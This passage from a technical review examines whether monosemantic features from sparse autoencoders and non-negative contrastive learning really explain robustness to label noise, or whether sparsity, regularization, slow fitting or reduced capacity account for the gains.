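Cui and colleagues' results show this pattern. Ordinary features scored 10.00% with 10 classes and 1.00% with 100 at every width they tried. The score's definition alone would produce these flat scores, but Cui and colleagues took them as confirmation that ordinary training can't align coordinates with concepts.

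Zhang and colleagues report the same 1.0% for ordinary features on ImageNet-100, compared with 7.2% for the SAE and 12.3% for NCL. The 1.0% is the lowest score possible, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how polysemantic the ordinary features were.

They may not have used the same cutoff throughout. When they compared correct and incorrect answers, the most active coordinates of a contrastive network had average scores between 9.4% and 22.5%. If these coordinates were ordinary features, those scores are hard to reconcile with every coordinate being active on every picture.

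Sparsity also limits how high the score can go. Suppose there are C equally common classes and a coordinate is active on a share p of the pictures. One class makes up only 1/C of all pictures, so

1/C ≤ SC ≤ 1/(Cp)

as long as p is at least 1/C. For a coordinate with average activity on ImageNet-100, this gives:

| Representation | Share of values that are active | Possible range | Reported average |
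| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | about 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| SAE | 12.5% | 1–8% | 7.2% |
| NCL | about 10% | 1–10% | 12.3% |

The NCL average can exceed 10% because some coordinates fire much less often than others and have a higher limit. (The 10% activity figure comes from Wang and colleagues' networks, so it may also be slightly off for Zhang and colleagues'.) The three methods rank in the order we would expect from their sparsity. Their scores still carry some information, since the SAE could have scored 1% but came close to its limit.

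Chance also inflates the scores of rarely active neurons. Take a test set of 5,000 pictures, with 50 in each of 100 classes. A neuron that fires on 10 of them at random will have an expected consistency of about 14%, because two of the 10 pictures will often share a class. That's higher than the average for NCL. A neuron that fires on 500 pictures at random will score only about 2%. Wang and colleagues mention that many NCL coordinates fire on only a few examples, so chance could account for a fair amount of NCL's average. They could have checked by shuffling each coordinate's activations among the pictures and recomputing the score.

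In NCL networks trained on CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues correlated how often each coordinate fired with its consistency score at ten points during training. The rank correlation was always between −0.86 and −0.91, so firing frequency alone predicts most of the consistency ranking. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since class-specific neurons are bound to fire rarely.

They argue that sparsity doesn't fully explain the results of their method, BayesNCL, which adds learned gates that switch coordinates off. On ImageNet-100 it scored 36.1%, compared with 14.9% for NCL, even though its "activation ratio" was higher. But this ratio appears to be the share of coordinates that are ever active, since they report 0.95 for NCL on CIFAR-10, where Wang and colleagues found most values to be zero. A network could therefore have a higher ratio even if each coordinate is active less often.

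The comparison with a top-K version of NCL is also inconclusive. The top-K version keeps the largest 60% of values on ImageNet-100 and 80% on CIFAR, which hardly restricts it if about 90% of the values are already zero.

Two of their other results are better evidence that consistency isn't just sparsity. On CIFAR-100, consistency was 5.7% when the gates' target was 10% active and 22.0% when it was 80%. Pushing harder for zeros therefore lowered consistency, although they don't report how many zeros each network ended up with.

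They also computed how evenly each coordinate's total activation spreads over the classes, using the entropy −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share that goes to class c. This score isn't stuck at its limit for ordinary features. On ImageNet-100 it averaged 4.59 for ordinary features and 3.28 for NCL, equivalent to an even spread over about 98 and 27 classes. So ordinary features probably are less class-specific. But the calculation uses absolute values, so a coordinate that is strongly positive for dogs and strongly negative for boats appears to respond equally to both.

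### SAEs with different numbers of active units

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained SAEs with 8,192 units on the outputs of three vision models, with 32, 64 or 128 units active per picture. Binary class purity fell for every model as more units were active. For a ViT trained with class labels, it fell from 24.4% to 12.7% to 6.5%.

The limit derived above explains much of this. They computed purity on the ImageNet-1K validation set, which has 1,000 equally common classes. The purity of a unit with average activity can't exceed 25.6% with 32 active units per picture, 12.8% with 64, or 6.4% with 128. The ViT's scores nearly match these limits. Purity would have fallen even if the SAE's units had been as class-specific as possible in all three cases.

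MonoScore has no such limit. If a neuron fires at random, its expected score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, however rarely it fires. The drop in MonoScore in all of Jacquier and colleagues' comparisons is therefore more informative. For the ViT on ImageNet, it fell from 0.346 to 0.239 and 0.155. Pach and colleagues had found the same pattern, which they summarized as "Sparsity drives monosemanticity". The images that activate a unit do seem to become more alike when fewer units are allowed to be active.

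MonoScore can also change while the limit on active units stays fixed. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on the activations that the top-k step would discard. With at most 32 active units, the ViT's MonoScore on ImageNet rose from 0.346 to 0.474, while the SAE reconstructed its input about as well as before. A robustness experiment could compare SAEs trained with and without this penalty to vary coherence without changing the sparsity limit.

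Zhang and colleagues also judged MonoLoRA by sparsity. They write that higher sparsity indicates stronger monosemanticity, but the random neuron above is a counterexample. The link may still hold for features that a network learned under pressure to be useful.

### Why decorrelation can't identify monosemantic neurons

Suppose that a representation z has the identity matrix I as its covariance, meaning that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Rotating it with an orthogonal matrix R gives

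Cov(Rz) = R Cov(z) Rᵀ = R I Rᵀ = R Rᵀ = I

The rotated coordinates are just as uncorrelated. Suppose one coordinate responds only to dogs and another only to boats, and the two have equal variances and no correlation. Rotating them by 45° gives (dog + boat)/√2 and (dog − boat)/√2. Each new coordinate responds to both dogs and boats, but their covariance is zero because it equals half the difference between the two original variances.

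A perfect decorrelation score is therefore compatible with complete polysemanticity. If the variances differ, rotation usually does introduce correlations, but then decorrelation only picks out the directions that keep the covariance matrix diagonal, and those directions may not correspond to concepts.

The same problem appears in the theory behind NCL. Wang and colleagues prove that in an ideal case, where each picture belongs to exactly one hidden class, the best representation has one active coordinate per picture. The average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ is then the identity matrix, which they call perfect orthogonality. But every rotation of the representation has the same property, and the monosemantic version differs only in having no negative values. Decorrelation may still be a sensible training target, but finding that it improves robustness wouldn't show that monosemanticity does.

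### How well do the scores agree?

In Jacquier and colleagues' results on ImageNet with 32 active units, three scores put the same three SAEs in three different orders:

| SAE trained on | MonoScore | Binary purity | Weighted purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.220 | 0.290 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.285 | 0.358 |
| ViT trained with labels | 0.346 | 0.244 | 0.417 |

The ViT comes last on MonoScore and first on weighted purity, perhaps because it learned from ImageNet's own class labels. A researcher who chose the score after seeing the results could therefore make it look like either the most or the least monosemantic model.

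Filus and Pokuciński compared TMS with MonoScore in 54 SAEs trained on three vision models. They calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across the units of each SAE, and it ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. The correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3, a vision model that learned without captions. The lowest values came from SAEs trained on CLIP.

The encoder probably explains part of the difference. The average similarity between two pictures is 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model trained on pictures and text) and only 0.07 in DINOv3. A random neuron would get roughly these MonoScores, so a score of 0.5 is near chance with CLIP but well above chance with DINOv3. Filus and Pokuciński found that CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest when they judged SAEs with each encoder. MonoScores from different encoders shouldn't be compared without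 subtracting this baseline.

Even on the same network, the size of NCL's advantage depends on the score. Wang and colleagues also used SEPIN, which estimates how much information about the picture is unique to a coordinate. On ImageNet-100 (with scores multiplied by 100), NCL's best coordinate scored 7.43, and the ordinary network's best scored 0.88. Averaged over all coordinates, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. By this measure, a minority of NCL's coordinates are much more distinctive than the ordinary network's, but its average coordinate is about as distinctive. NCL's semantic consistency, however, which is also averaged over coordinates, is twelve times the ordinary network's.

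### Tests of validity

Two scores can agree without either being valid, since both might follow sparsity. Pach and colleagues instead measured how often MonoScore matched people's judgments of which of two neurons had the more focused set of top-activating pictures. This is a sensible test, but the top pictures can make a neuron look more focused than it is. In one of Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' examples, a unit's strongest activations were all for polar bears and ice, while its weaker ones included sports and food.

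Filus and Pokuciński tried a more practical test. They trained a linear probe on each SAE's units, removed the units with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. If each class depends on a few monosemantic units, the fall should be large. With one unit removed, the correlation between an SAE's average TMS and the fall in accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.84 for the three vision models, and between 0.72 and 0.88 for MonoScore.

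These correlations are high, but sparsity is a confounder here too. The SAEs had 10, 32 or 64 active units, and TMS tended to be higher in SAEs with fewer. Removing one of 10 active units takes away more of the representation than removing one of 64, whatever the units mean. The correlations would be more convincing among SAEs with the same number of active units.

Random networks are a harsher test, because a good measure of learned meaning should give them low scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. It then used automated interpretability scoring, in which one language model describes what activates a unit and another predicts from that description where the unit will fire. The scores were similar for random and trained models.

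This result means that a high score isn't evidence that a network has learned anything, and whatever makes a trained network robust presumably has to be learned. The units of the random models may still have had consistent meanings, because a random network still receives real text, and a unit that reliably fires on one word is easy to describe.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. The best of these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data, where the true features were known, trained SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. So an SAE can do well on the usual scores without finding the features that generated the data.

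The results may not carry over to Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, because both tests used language models and automated interpretability is a different score from semantic consistency or MonoScore. But the results still make it hard to assume that features are more meaningful just because they come from an SAE.

### What would make the claim falsifiable

If researchers measure monosemanticity by sparsity, any method that adds zeros increases monosemanticity by definition, and no experiment can separate the claim that monosemanticity makes networks robust from the claim that sparsity does. To test the first claim, they need a measure that can be low for a sparse representation and high for a less sparse one. They also need to choose the measure, the cutoff for "active" and the layer before seeing the robustness results. Otherwise, with nine scores to choose from, they could probably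 find one that fits the results.

Existing scores can be adapted for this, for example by subtracting the semantic consistency a neuron gets when its activations are shuffled among the pictures. In the invented example, shuffling gives the boat, stripe and random neurons expected scores of about 15%, 13% and 27%. Subtracting these leaves about 85, 12 and 3 points, so the stripe neuron now scores higher than the random one. The adjusted score still undervalues the stripe neuron, because its concept isn't one of the labels. Subtracting the encoder's average similarity from MonoScore might work better, if the encoder captures the relevant concepts.

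With such a measure, the claim could be shown to be false. If it is true, then among representations computed from the same frozen network with the same share of zeros, those with higher scores should lose less accuracy as more training labels become wrong. One test would be to add the missing control, an equally sparse SAE with random weights. If this SAE had a near-zero adjusted score but matched the trained SAE's accuracy under heavy label noise, monosemanticity would not be needed to explain the gain.

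## Could the gains come from added regularization or a changed training process?

Added regularization could explain much of the gain from monosemantic features when labels are wrong or examples are few, because almost anything that limits overfitting helps in both cases. Slower training could have the same effect. Nobody has run the experiments that would rule out these explanations, but research on noisy labels shows that such effects can be at least as large as the gains Zhang and colleagues reported.

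### Why almost any regularizer helps

Even at 90% label noise, the true label in ImageNet-100 is still about 11 times as common as any wrong one. A classifier that gives every boathouse the most common label among boathouses will therefore classify them all correctly.

The trouble is that this pattern barely lowers the training loss. Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability they assign to the label in the training set. Guessing evenly among 100 classes gives a loss of ln 100, or 4.605. A classifier that recognized every picture perfectly, and also knew how often the labels were wrong, would assign 10% to the true class and 0.91% to each other class. Its loss would be

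−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.0091 ≈ 4.461

Learning every general pattern in the data therefore lowers the loss by only 0.144. Memorizing the labels of individual pictures could lower it by another 4.461, which is about 97% of the total possible reduction.

The ideal classifier is also not very confident. It gives the true class 11 times the probability of any other class, so the true class's score (before the conversion to probabilities) is higher by ln 11, or about 2.4. With clean labels, the gap between scores has no such limit, and the loss keeps falling as it grows. A penalty on large weights keeps the gap small, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which class ranks first. Weight decay can therefore prevent a lot of memorization with little loss of accuracy, whether or not the features are monosemantic.

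### How much standard regularizers achieve

Networks tend to learn the shared pattern first and individual wrong labels later. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and data in well-separated clusters. In the first steps, the weights stay near their random starting values and the network fits only the correct labels. To fit the wrong ones, the weights have to move much farther, which takes many more steps. The theorem covers only moderate noise, at most 25% wrong labels when there are two classes. In an experiment, Li and colleagues randomized half the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a network that stopped training early still gave the true label for nearly every training picture.

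*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found a sign of these two stages on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes. The network's predictions matched the wrong labels less and less often at first, as it learned the true pattern, but later matched them 100% of the time.

Explicit regularizers also reduced memorization in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. Weight decay, dropout (setting random activations to zero during training) and label smoothing (training towards less than full confidence) all had this effect. With strong weight decay, the network reproduced almost none of the wrong labels.

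Penalizing activations can also help, which is relevant because SAEs and NCL both change the activations. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) studied SAM, an optimizer that looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much. With 30% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 52.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 69.5% with SAM. Baek and colleagues noticed that SAM kept the last layer's weights and input activations small. Adding a penalty on the size of both to ordinary training raised accuracy to 60.8%, about half of SAM's gain. With clean labels, the same penalty gained only about one point. Monosemantic features show a similar pattern, with large gains under heavy noise and almost none without it.

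Monosemanticity's larger advantage at higher noise levels is also weak evidence that monosemanticity itself helps, because pruning shows the same pattern. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, studied pruning, which removes a network's smallest weights and retrains the rest. For one network on CIFAR-10, pruning raised accuracy by 5.2 points at 15% label noise, 16.1 at 30% and 34.6 at 60%. They attributed this to regularization, since narrower networks did nearly as well under noise without pruning.

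*Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to providing the control missing from the monosemanticity experiments. Wang and Zhang, who are not the team behind NCL, trained linear probes on the frozen features of 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, some mislabeled, and compared a default weight penalty with one tuned on 1,000 other, correctly labeled pictures. At 40% label noise, tuning raised accuracy from 61.4% to 78.6% for ResNet-18, from 58.2% to 75.6% for VGG-16, and from 50.2% to 85.9% for EfficientNet-B0. Tuning didn't change the features, so a change in their monosemanticity can't explain these gains.

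All three are larger than the 11.2 points that the SAE gained on ImageNet-100 at 90% noise. But the probes in this study were probably more prone to overfitting. They had about eight training pictures per input dimension for ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and three for EfficientNet-B0, compared with roughly 60 for Zhang and colleagues' probes on ImageNet-100. The number of classes may matter too. Wang and Zhang also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most, a cruder remedy that gained 12.7 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, but only 4.6 on CIFAR-100 at 80%. They don't report a tuned penalty for CIFAR-100. Tuning the penalty would probably recover much of the SAE's gain, but it's hard to tell whether it would recover all of it.

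Memorizing random labels may do little harm when a whole network is trained. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs while also giving them pictures of cars with random labels. Shallow networks, and classifiers on fixed features, got worse at cats and dogs as they memorized the car labels. Larger, deeper networks hardly got worse, and they performed best after memorizing every random label.

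This makes early stopping a better explanation for the probe results, where the features are fixed, than for the results of fine-tuning a whole network. Still, only 20% of the labels in the main experiment were random. Baek and colleagues found that accuracy peaked partway through training in a ResNet-18, the same kind of network that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned. Early stopping could easily matter again at 80% or 90% noise.

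Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also reproduced both behaviors in a model they could solve exactly. One component of the similarity between inputs helps the model learn the shared rule, and another helps it fit individual labels. Their relative strength determines whether training should stop early. At one ratio, training to the end works better than stopping at any earlier point, even with many random labels. The form of a representation can therefore make memorization less harmful, so monosemanticity could have a real effect. But the model has no neurons with meanings, so the result isn't evidence for monosemanticity over other changes to the representation.

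### Lower training accuracy, higher validation accuracy

The few-label experiments show directly that the non-negative loss reduced overfitting. The table compares the non-negative and ordinary losses, in percentage points. The last two columns give the gap between training and validation accuracy.

| ImageNet-100 pictures used | Change in training accuracy | Change in validation accuracy | Gap, ordinary loss | Gap, non-negative loss |
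| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −4.9 | +3.7 | 39.3 | 30.7 |
| 20% | −3.4 | +2.0 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| 50% | −1.2 | +1.7 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| 100% | −1.3 | +0.5 | 14.9 | 13.1 |

Zhang and colleagues take the lower training accuracy and higher validation accuracy as a sign that monosemanticity makes representations less likely to overfit. Ordinary regularization would be expected to produce the same pattern, including the larger effect on smaller training sets.

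Slower training could also explain why the shortfall in training accuracy is largest in the shortest run. All the runs lasted 100 epochs, but an epoch on a tenth of the images has about a tenth as many weight updates, assuming the same batch size. If the non-negative loss makes a network fit its training set more slowly, the shortfall should be largest where there are the fewest updates.

Researchers could check by recording training and validation accuracy after each epoch and comparing the two networks at equal training accuracy. With 10% of the pictures, the network trained with the non-negative loss ended at 83.6% training accuracy and 52.9% validation accuracy. If the ordinary network also had about 53% validation accuracy when its training accuracy passed 83.6%, it trained for too long. If its validation accuracy was still 49% at that point, the non-negative loss did something that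 stopping early can't.

### What if regularization is how monosemanticity works?

Zhang and colleagues could accept everything so far, since they describe monosemantic fine-tuning as a regularizer. The neurons did become more class-specific by their measure, semantic consistency. With 20% of the pictures, it was 2.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.4% after fine-tuning with the non-negative loss.

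This reply is reasonable, and showing that the method regularizes doesn't refute it. The reply's strength depends on whether the method would regularize just as much if the neurons had no specific meaning.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning several networks with the same non-negative loss and the same share of zeros, but with starting features that differ in how class-specific they are. If monosemanticity regularizes the networks, those with more class-specific neurons should memorize fewer wrong labels. If the constraint on the activations does, all the networks should memorize about the same number.

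Researchers could also look at individual classes. Suppose that boathouses have a dedicated neuron after non-negative fine-tuning and jeans don't. If the dedicated neuron prevents memorization, the method should reduce memorization more for boathouses than for jeans. Boathouses are easier to begin with, so researchers should compare this difference with the effect of weight decay on the same two classes. If both methods help the same classes by similar amounts, the dedicated neurons probably contribute little to the reduction.

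Zhang and colleagues report training accuracy for the few-label experiments but not for the noisy-label ones, where it would be especially informative to measure performance on correct and wrong labels separately. Jin and colleagues did this for pruning. In the unpruned network, the training loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on wrong labels than on correct ones, so the network had memorized nearly all the labels. In the best pruned networks, it was 1.38 to 2.97 higher.

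### How smaller features can act like early stopping

A fixed number of epochs isn't the same amount of training for every representation. Let f be the features of a picture, w_c the probe's weights for class c, and p_c the probability it assigns to that class. Let y_c be 1 for the picture's training label and 0 for the other classes. A gradient step on this picture with learning rate η changes the weights, and the score of any picture with features f′, by

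Δw_c = −η (p_c − y_c) f

Δ(w_c · f′) = −η (p_c − y_c) (f · f′)

If all the features are half as large, f · f′ is a quarter as large, so each training step changes the scores by a quarter as much. Fifty epochs on these features fit the probe about as much as 12 or 13 epochs on the originals. If the probe also uses weight decay, the penalty is effectively four times as strong, because the weights must be twice as large to produce the same scores.

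Zeros can slow fitting in the same way. If a representation's values are symmetric around zero, a ReLU removes half of f · f on average, so training on a picture moves that picture's own score towards its label half as fast. For least-squares problems, stopping training after time t acts much like a weight penalty of strength 1/t, as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová review. A probe on smaller or sparser features could therefore resist wrong labels just because it hasn't had time to learn them.

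The effect could also go the other way, because a probe on an SAE with large activations would fit faster than the ordinary probe. Zhang and colleagues don't report how large the different features were. The optimizer also matters, since some optimizers partly correct for the size of the gradients. The best hint of slow fitting is NCL's result on CIFAR-100, where it was 1.8 points behind ordinary features with clean labels and 9.6 points ahead at 90% noise. A probe that hadn't finished learning would show a similar pattern. But slow fitting doesn't explain why NCL's accuracy went up when 10% of the labels were wrong.

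The second equation also suggests how monosemanticity itself could help. The probe learns what boathouses have in common through the products f · f′ between different boathouses, and mislabeled jeans disturb it through the products between jeans and boathouses. Features that respond to only one class make the products between boathouses large and those between jeans and boathouses zero.

Zeros in random places would not have this effect. If each picture activated a random 256 of 2,048 units, two pictures of boathouses would share about 32 active units, the same as a picture of a boathouse and one of a pair of jeans, and the probe couldn't learn the classes. So the zeros have to preserve some information about which pictures are alike. But features can do that without each having a single meaning, and the dot products between pictures' activations stay the same if a rotation mixes the neurons.

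These explanations are less convincing for altered pictures, because the probes in those tests learned from clean labels and had less to gain from regularization. NCL retrains the whole network, so a changed training process might explain its gains of up to 4.4 points under Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues gained a similar amount on corrupted pictures just by changing the learning schedule of the early layers. An SAE gained at most 1.8 points, and it leaves the network unchanged, so only the training of the SAE and the probe can differ.

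### Changing monosemanticity without changing the loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) showed in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that monosemanticity doesn't have to rise and fall with how well a network fits its data, so it may be possible to separate the two. They generated data with 512 features, each present 1/64 of the time, and compressed them at random into 64 numbers. A network with 1,024 neurons then had to recover the features. They presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

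Networks trained with different learning rates ended with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two.

Jermyn and colleagues could also produce monosemantic networks on purpose. They started each neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) near −1, so that no neuron fired at first. They applied weight decay to the biases, which gradually let the neurons become active, and switched it off for the second half of training. This method gave highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, again without a higher loss, and worked about as well as the more usual penalty on activations.

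So the training process can change what neurons respond to while performance stays the same. This helps the case for a causal link, because researchers can vary monosemanticity at a fixed loss. But a training setting such as the learning rate can also be a common cause. If a higher learning rate made a network both more monosemantic and more robust, the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

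We can't tell from the experiment which of these happens, because every batch contained new data, so the networks couldn't overfit, and Jermyn and colleagues didn't test robustness. The obvious next step is to freeze networks with equal loss and train probes on them using wrong labels. Sparsity would still be a confound. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, so the monosemantic networks were probably sparser.

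The loss also stayed the same only under some conditions. On a second task, which required absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. On the original task, making networks with 256 to 512 neurons more monosemantic slightly raised the loss. Real networks probably have more features than neurons, so they may be closer to this last case.

### A precedent from visual question answering

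A very similar claim has already failed a test of this kind. Systems that answer questions about pictures often ignore the picture and rely on which answers are common. If the answer to "What color is the banana?" is usually "yellow", a system can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalizes this by making different answers common in training and in testing.

HINT and SCR, which train systems to be more sensitive to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant, raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points. Their inventors credited the gains to better use of the picture. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with reversed human ratings, which taught the system to look at irrelevant regions, and with random ratings, either fixed or redrawn every epoch.

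| Guidance | HINT, test accuracy (%) | SCR, test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The useless guidance worked just as well. None of the differences between the guided versions was statistically significant, and any two versions of a method got mostly the same questions right and wrong.

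Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, so Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making the systems forget which answers were common. They tested this with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. A system trained with the penalty on a fixed 1% of the training data reached 48.9% accuracy without any guidance about where to look.

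The relevant guidance had some of its intended effect, since systems that received it were more likely than the others to base correct answers on relevant regions, though they did so for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. This made no difference to accuracy. A rise in semantic consistency is similarly weak evidence that a method made the network more robust, because it shows only that the method changed the neurons as intended.

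Monosemantic features do have one advantage in this comparison. HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQAv2, a related dataset in which the common answers stay the same. SAE and NCL features lost little or no accuracy with clean labels in most of the tests. If these features are acting as regularizers, they are better ones than HINT and SCR were.

### The missing controls

A fair test would give ordinary features the same chance to avoid overfitting:

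| Control on ordinary features | What a match with the SAE or NCL would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Weight decay, with its strength tuned | A standard penalty is enough |
| Early stopping | Ordinary probes did badly because they trained for too long |
| Dropout on the probe's inputs | Random zeros during training are enough |
| Only the 256 largest of the 2,048 values kept | The SAE's learned units aren't needed |

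The last control is as sparse as the SAE and needs no training. An SAE with random weights would serve the same purpose. Researchers should use a sparsity-adjusted score to confirm that either control's features are less meaningful than the trained SAE's. Both controls will also lose some information, and the amount may differ from what the trained SAE loses.

The baselines should cover more than one regularizer and more than one strength. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compared ordinary weight decay with a version that pushes weight matrices towards a simpler structure, keeping the strength of each fixed. At 60% label noise on MNIST, the second version was 17.78 points ahead. If two kinds of weight decay can differ by that much, a poorly chosen baseline could easily create a gain of 11 points. Early stopping and weight decay also need separate tests, because the best version of one doesn't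 always match the best version of the other.

The SAE and NCL probes should get the same tuning, on the same correctly labeled validation pictures. They might also improve, in which case the gap could remain. Rescaling all the features to the same average size would remove the simplest cause of different fitting speeds. The probe experiments would be easy to run, because Zhang and colleagues have published code that trains the probes from configuration files, and most of the controls need only new settings or a few extra lines of code.

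If a tuned probe on ordinary features reached about 46% accuracy at 90% noise on ImageNet-100, it would match the SAE without monosemantic features. If the tuned probe stayed near 35% and the meaningless sparse features did no better, regularization and slow fitting would be poor explanations, and the case for monosemanticity would be much stronger.

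## Could the gains come from reduced capacity?

Reduced capacity could explain part of the gains under label noise, because a classifier has less to use for memorizing wrong labels when its representation carries less information. Zhang and colleagues support their own explanation with a toy model and two theorems, but these don't separate monosemanticity from capacity. In both the toy model and the theorems, the monosemantic features also carry less information about the label, and the theorems favor these features at high noise only because of an arbitrary choice of scale.

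### What each method removes

The SAE's TopK step keeps 256 of 2,048 values, NCL's ReLU discards negative values, and MonoLoRA's outer ReLU lets an update raise a layer's outputs but never lower them. It's less clear how much each of these reduces capacity.

An SAE can't add information about a picture, but it may not lose much either. The choice of which 256 units are active could by itself encode about 1,100 bits, far more than is needed to tell 100 classes apart. The probe also has as many weights as before. How easily it memorizes labels depends largely on how many independent directions the features vary in, and TopK could even increase that number, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

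NCL applies its ReLU during pretraining, so the network can learn to put what it needs into positive values. MonoLoRA's restriction might protect a model's safety training just by keeping the model closer to its original state. But MonoLoRA did slightly better than LoRA on both tasks, so it evidently had enough capacity to learn them.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues did vary the number of active units in the SAE. The table gives probe accuracy (%) on ImageNet-100.

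| Wrong labels | No SAE | 1,024 active | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Reducing the SAE's active units from 1,024 to 256 lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with clean labels and raised it by 6.8 points at 90% noise. That's what we would expect if the SAE helped by removing information. Two other results fit that explanation less well. With 1,024 active units, the SAE raised accuracy by 4.4 points at 90% noise without lowering it on clean labels. And going from 256 units to 64 lowered accuracy by another 1.9 points with clean labels but barely raised it at 90% noise.

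Neither detail is decisive. The SAE may first remove information that doesn't help distinguish the classes, which wouldn't show up in clean accuracy, and later remove information that does. Monosemanticity could also explain the table, since Jacquier and colleagues found that SAE units become more coherent when fewer are active.

### A larger effect without monosemanticity

The same appendix confirms that the main experiments probed the projector's output, and it compares this layer with the one below. These are the results for ordinary contrastive features:

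| Wrong labels | Before the projector | After the projector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| 30% | 49.3 | 60.1 |
| 60% | 33.0 | 54.9 |
| 90% | 9.7 | 34.4 |

At 90% noise, the projector adds 24.7 points, about twice the gain from the SAE or NCL. It isn't designed to produce monosemantic features, and by Zhang and colleagues' measure, the ordinary features taken after it are as polysemantic as they can be.

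Two studies suggest that the projector works by removing information. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) derives bounds on accuracy in later tasks and concludes that a good projector filters out whatever is irrelevant to the contrastive objective. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) argues that the projector has to collapse the directions that differ between altered copies of a picture. If the alterations change colors, for example, the projector removes color information that a later task may need. This loss of information would explain why the projector lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, and could also explain why the projector helps so much with wrong labels.

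The probe before the projector should overfit less than the one after it, because that layer has only 512 values, which gives the probe a quarter as many weights and around 250 training pictures per input. Yet it loses 19 points at just 30% noise. Perhaps the learning rate was too high for these features, so each batch of wrong labels changed the weights too much. In that case, much of the 24.7 points comes from the probe's settings rather than from lost information.

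NCL made no difference before the projector, where it reached 9.8% at 90% noise. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable because NCL's features aren't guaranteed to be monosemantic at that layer, but nothing makes them sparse or non-negative there either.

Compression can also help when a whole network trains on wrong labels. In *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) used Nested Dropout, which keeps only the first k channels of a layer and draws a new k at each training step. The network therefore learns to put the most useful information in the earliest channels. After training, they picked the k that worked best on validation data. Combined with Co-teaching, in which two networks choose training examples for each other, compression reached 84.5% accuracy on ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal pictures with real labeling mistakes, compared with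 83.4% for the best earlier method. The gain isn't due to compression alone, but none of it depended on making channels monosemantic.

### The toy model

Zhang and colleagues' toy experiment uses artificial data with 40 concepts. Each concept is zero 20% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The label is the strongest concept. A linear network, h = WᵀWx, compresses the 40 values to 20 dimensions and expands them back to 40, and a linear classifier then learns to predict the label from h.

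They compared two versions of this network. The monosemantic one keeps 20 concepts and drops the other 20. The polysemantic one keeps more than 20, so the concepts' directions overlap.

| Test | Monosemantic | Polysemantic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 90% wrong training labels | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Noise added to test inputs | 0.19 | 0.16 |

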